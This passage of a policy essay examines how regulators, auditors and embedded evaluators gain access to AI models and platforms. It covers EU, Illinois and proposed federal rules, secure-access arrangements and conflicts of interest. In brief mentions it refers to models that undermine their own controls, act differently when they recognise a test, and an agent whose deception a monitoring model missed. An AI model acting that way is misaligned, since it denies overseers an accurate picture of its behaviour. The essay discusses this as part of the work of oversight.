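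The company has a month to respond to a critical report. It must explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or justify not following them and say what it will do instead. This gives the audit some effect even if the Commission takes no action.

### Data for outside researchers

Article 40 lets researchers study these platforms without the platforms hiring or inviting them. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial stake in the outcome, discloses who funds the work and can keep the data safe. The project must help people understand risks to society in the EU, such as effects on elections or children, or assess the measures taken against those risks. If the regulator approves the application, it asks the platform for the data.

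The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change to the request. It may do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researcher's needs. Microsoft could end a discussion with Police Scotland by calling information commercially sensitive, but a platform that uses this argument under Article 40 has to present it to a regulator and offer an alternative.

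This procedure has been available only since October 2025, when the detailed rules came into force. Researchers have had longer to use another part of Article 40, which covers publicly visible data, such as posts. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three failures, including obstructing access to public data. The fine shows that the Commission will enforce the rule, but it came more than two years after the duty first applied to X, and a researcher studying an election would have needed the data much sooner.

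Neither article covers AI models as such. A researcher could use Article 40 to study how a platform's recommendations affect teenagers, but not to obtain the weights of the language model in the hospital's hiring tool.

### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can do this to check compliance when the developer's documents aren't sufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

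The office can request access through the developer's programming interface or by other appropriate technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention activations or fine-tuning, so a developer could dispute whether a particular white-box test is appropriate. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion for refusing access, which is hundreds of times the highest penalty for a single violation in California, New York or Illinois.

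The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so it is too soon to judge the power by its results. A slow procedure may limit the power's usefulness. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for access, and it can evaluate compliance only after finding the documents insufficient. Asking for documents first is fair and takes little effort, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time testing starts.

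### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Supporters of compulsory audits had also wanted them in California's and New York's laws, but neither final law included them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

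The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may make the auditor read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare hundreds of pages, or to defend a finding if the developer disputes it.

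The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which requires that the developer follow its own safety framework. A vague framework would therefore leave the auditor little to check. PwC had the same problem with Facebook's own criteria.

The Act mentions access to materials but not to the model itself. An auditor could argue that checking a safeguard requires testing it, and a developer might reply that its internal test report is enough. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares these audits to those under the Digital Services Act and describes them as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. That describes the aim fairly, but an auditor who sees only documents could struggle to show that risk management works.

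It isn't clear what would happen if a developer gave the auditor access but withheld an important file. The Act sets a penalty for failing to have an audit but no separate one for withholding evidence from the auditor, so the state's attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the file didn't meet the Act's requirements. The auditor must describe the methods and the nature of the information reviewed, but doesn't have to list what the developer refused to provide.

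The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full text. Legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some full reports, since the Act exempts full reports from freedom of information requests. Until the state obtains a full report, the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue a developer using a version which that developer redacted.

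Federal law may eventually replace these audits. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft that also includes independent audits. Illinois would let developers comply with a federal rule instead of its own Act if that rule met several conditions, including audit requirements at least as strict as the Act's.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require much deeper access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes them at length.

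One of Amodei's principles would have government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model for risks related to biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Another principle would require developers to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Amodei also wants a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors, and a limit on how fast the whole industry advances.

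Covering internal use would fill a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues against testing only finished models, although Apollo evaluates models and would benefit from such a law.

Some developers have begun to give evaluators access voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

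METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early result of this approach, shows both its value and its limits. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

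Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence, and outsiders can't check.

OpenAI has been more restrictive. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months with "scoped rules of access". They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and they may publicly explain the limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and three similar agreements, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The difference could affect what the evaluators find,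 because they may have to request and justify access to follow up on something odd in another team's records, which an employee could often check directly.

Critics have objected to Amodei's plan for several reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that make many small, custom models can't.

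Congress could partly meet this objection by exempting smaller companies, as Illinois does for developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less. A company that grew past the limit would still have to compete with rivals that already had compliance departments. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, so exempting their makers could leave out a real danger.

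In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a September response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's November plan answers part of this criticism by calling for binding law, and Amodei writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law that copied its current practice would burden it less than its competitors and might not make it change much.

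The plan will be hard to pass into law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the direction of the September essay. Democrats take control of Congress in January. One academic told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation, while another thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

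### Ways to protect secrets during an evaluation

A right to inspect a model leaves open where the evaluator will work and what they may take away. Developers can choose from several arrangements and often combine them.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it protects | What it costs the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised work on site | The evaluator uses the developer's computers in its offices, while staff watch or software logs the work | Weights, code and internal records | Travel, limited time and little privacy |
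| Secure room | The evaluator reads sensitive documents in a closed room without copying them | Trade secrets and security plans | No use of familiar tools, and little chance to consult colleagues |
| Remote queries on hidden weights | The evaluator sends a test program, which runs beside the weights and returns only approved results | The weights | Less freedom to explore, and reliance on the developer to run the right model |
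| Staged access | The evaluator starts with ordinary queries and receives more sensitive material as the findings justify it | Whatever the evaluator turns out not to need | Delay, and arguments about whether the next stage is justified |

A worried engineer may not speak freely while a manager supervises the interview, and a developer that can see every search the evaluator makes can prepare its answers. Private interviews would help, and so would an agreement that the developer may check the evaluator's logs for leaks but not use them to follow the investigation.

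Reading rooms work best for short, important documents, such as Microsoft's transfer risk assessments. They would not have worked for the 1,200 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation, which were far too long to read without software. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. AI summaries should be a last resort. GPT-5.6 Sol missed an agent's deception when it analysed the Hugging Face records, and an evaluator with only a summary could not have checked the original records.

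Remote queries are the most promising way to protect weights, because a developer can strictly limit how much data comes out. For example, if a model had 500 billion weights of two bytes each (10¹² bytes in all) and the developer let out 10 million bytes of results each day, copying the weights through that channel would take 10¹² / 10⁷ = 100,000 days, or about 274 years.

The same limit can obstruct honest work. If one layer of the model produces 10,000 activations for each word fragment, also at two bytes each, the activations for 500 fragments, less than a page of text, would use up the whole day's allowance. The evaluator could instead train a probe inside the system and take away only the finished probe, which might need about 20,000 bytes. However, the evaluator could not then study the raw activations later, perhaps after noticing something strange.

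A limit on data doesn't stop the developer from running the test on a different model. Goyal and colleagues found that swapped responses are hard to detect from predictions alone. An evaluator could ask for a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and compare it with the fingerprint of the version in use. Somebody independent would have to inspect the system that produces the fingerprints, because the comparison is only as reliable as that system.

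Staged access suits a hospital or a bias auditor, who may be able to answer most questions with ordinary queries and complete records. It is riskier when a model is about to go on sale. If an evaluation has three stages and the developer takes two weeks to approve each move to the next, an evaluator with six weeks would spend four of them waiting. A contract could instead grant further access automatically, for example by opening activations to the evaluator within two days if the model behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test.

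Embedded evaluators can use all these arrangements from inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that they can have deeper access under stronger security controls, because the material never has to leave. It recommends that they assess at least the monitoring and permissions of internal agents and the model's alignment. It also recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Without that procedure, an evaluator who discovered an attack in progress might take too long to alert the people in charge.

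### Testing without permission

Some useful testing is done by people no company has invited. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that sent the researchers copies of the adverts they saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy in line with its order from the FTC. An FTC official then wrote to the company that the order didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

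AI researchers can face the same difficulty when a developer's terms of use forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A researcher may need to make such attempts to find out whether the safeguards work, and the developer could then close the researcher's account and end the study.

American law only partly protects researchers. Since 2022, federal prosecutors have had a policy against bringing hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it isn't clear how far it covers research on matters such as bias, which may be unrelated to security. In 2024, the US government rejected a request for a copyright exemption that would have let researchers bypass digital locks on AI systems to study bias and other harmful outputs. The Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' problems came mainly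 from the companies that controlled the platforms, not from the copyright rule.

Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted "safe harbours", which would protect researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. A developer could promise not to sue or suspend a researcher who first reports dangerous flaws privately and avoids other people's data. The protection needs limits, since someone must still be liable if a careless test harms a third party. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid such a gap in liability.

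A safe harbour wouldn't give anyone more than black-box access, but it would protect people who don't depend on the developer for their next contract. They might publish results that an invited evaluator would hesitate to mention. The hospital has a simpler option, which is to write permission to test the hiring tool into its contract.

### Theft, trade secrets, cost and capture

Developers worry that every extra person with access to a model's weights could leak them or have an account stolen. This concern is serious, particularly for models that can help with cyberattacks, but it is a stronger argument against sending the weights to an evaluator than against letting the evaluator work inside the company under the same controls as its staff. Six evaluators add little to the risk from hundreds of employees. Unlike employees, outside evaluators may work for several competing developers, so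 developers can reasonably insist on strict confidentiality.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Deciding what the evaluator may publish is harder. Anthropic showed METR a great deal and then removed much of it from the report, and a competitor might have learned something useful from the removed evidence.

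Cost is a bigger obstacle for small developers than for large ones. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, far more than most companies can afford. A basic outside assessment costs much less, but even a large budget may not produce a reliable assessment. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

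The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators may go easy on the companies they depend on. For example, Anthropic's partner Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI appearing safe, even if its evaluators do excellent work. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A month later, it wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

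Evaluators have tried to limit conflicts of interest through their own rules. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally charges a market rate, refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and accepts no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also removes staff with a financial interest in a company from that evaluation. METR avoids fees altogether. Both still need the developer to give them access, and a critical report could make the developer less likely to invite them again.

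Embedding evaluators in a company could make this dependence worse, because people who spend months beside the company's staff may come to share the staff's assumptions. It could also have little effect on the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

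Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards, including compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Illinois has adopted only some of these safeguards. Its Act bans financial interests between developer and auditor and prohibits fees that depend on the result, but the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year.

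The Act already requires each large developer to pay the state a share of the cost of administering the law. If Illinois collected audit fees the same way and assigned the auditors itself, a developer could no longer replace an auditor who had written an unwelcome report.
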